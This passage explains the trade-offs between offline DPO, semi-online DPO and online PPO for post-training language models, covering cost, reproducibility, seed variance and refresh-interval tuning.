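Offline training costs less per run and involves fewer systems that can fail. At *Tulu 3*'s costs, a developer could try nine DPO settings in a grid and repeat the best ones for less than one PPO run. This makes up for some of DPO's sensitivity to hyperparameters, as long as the developer has a reliable way to choose between the results.

A fixed dataset also makes failures easier to investigate. A developer can inspect the pairs before training, rerun training on the same data with one setting changed, and give the data to another team to reproduce the result. In an online run, even a small numerical difference can change the later training data. Even with fixed data, though, results can vary between seeds, as they did in Li's DPO runs.

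Offline training saves the most when suitable pairs already exist. If a developer must first generate answers with the starting model and score them, an offline project needs much of the same equipment as an online one, though it uses that equipment only once. Semi-online DPO needs more resources than offline training but far fewer weight transfers than fully online training, and the generation machines can process many prompts between refreshes. The refresh interval also needs tuning, and an interval that worked in maths was unstable in chat.
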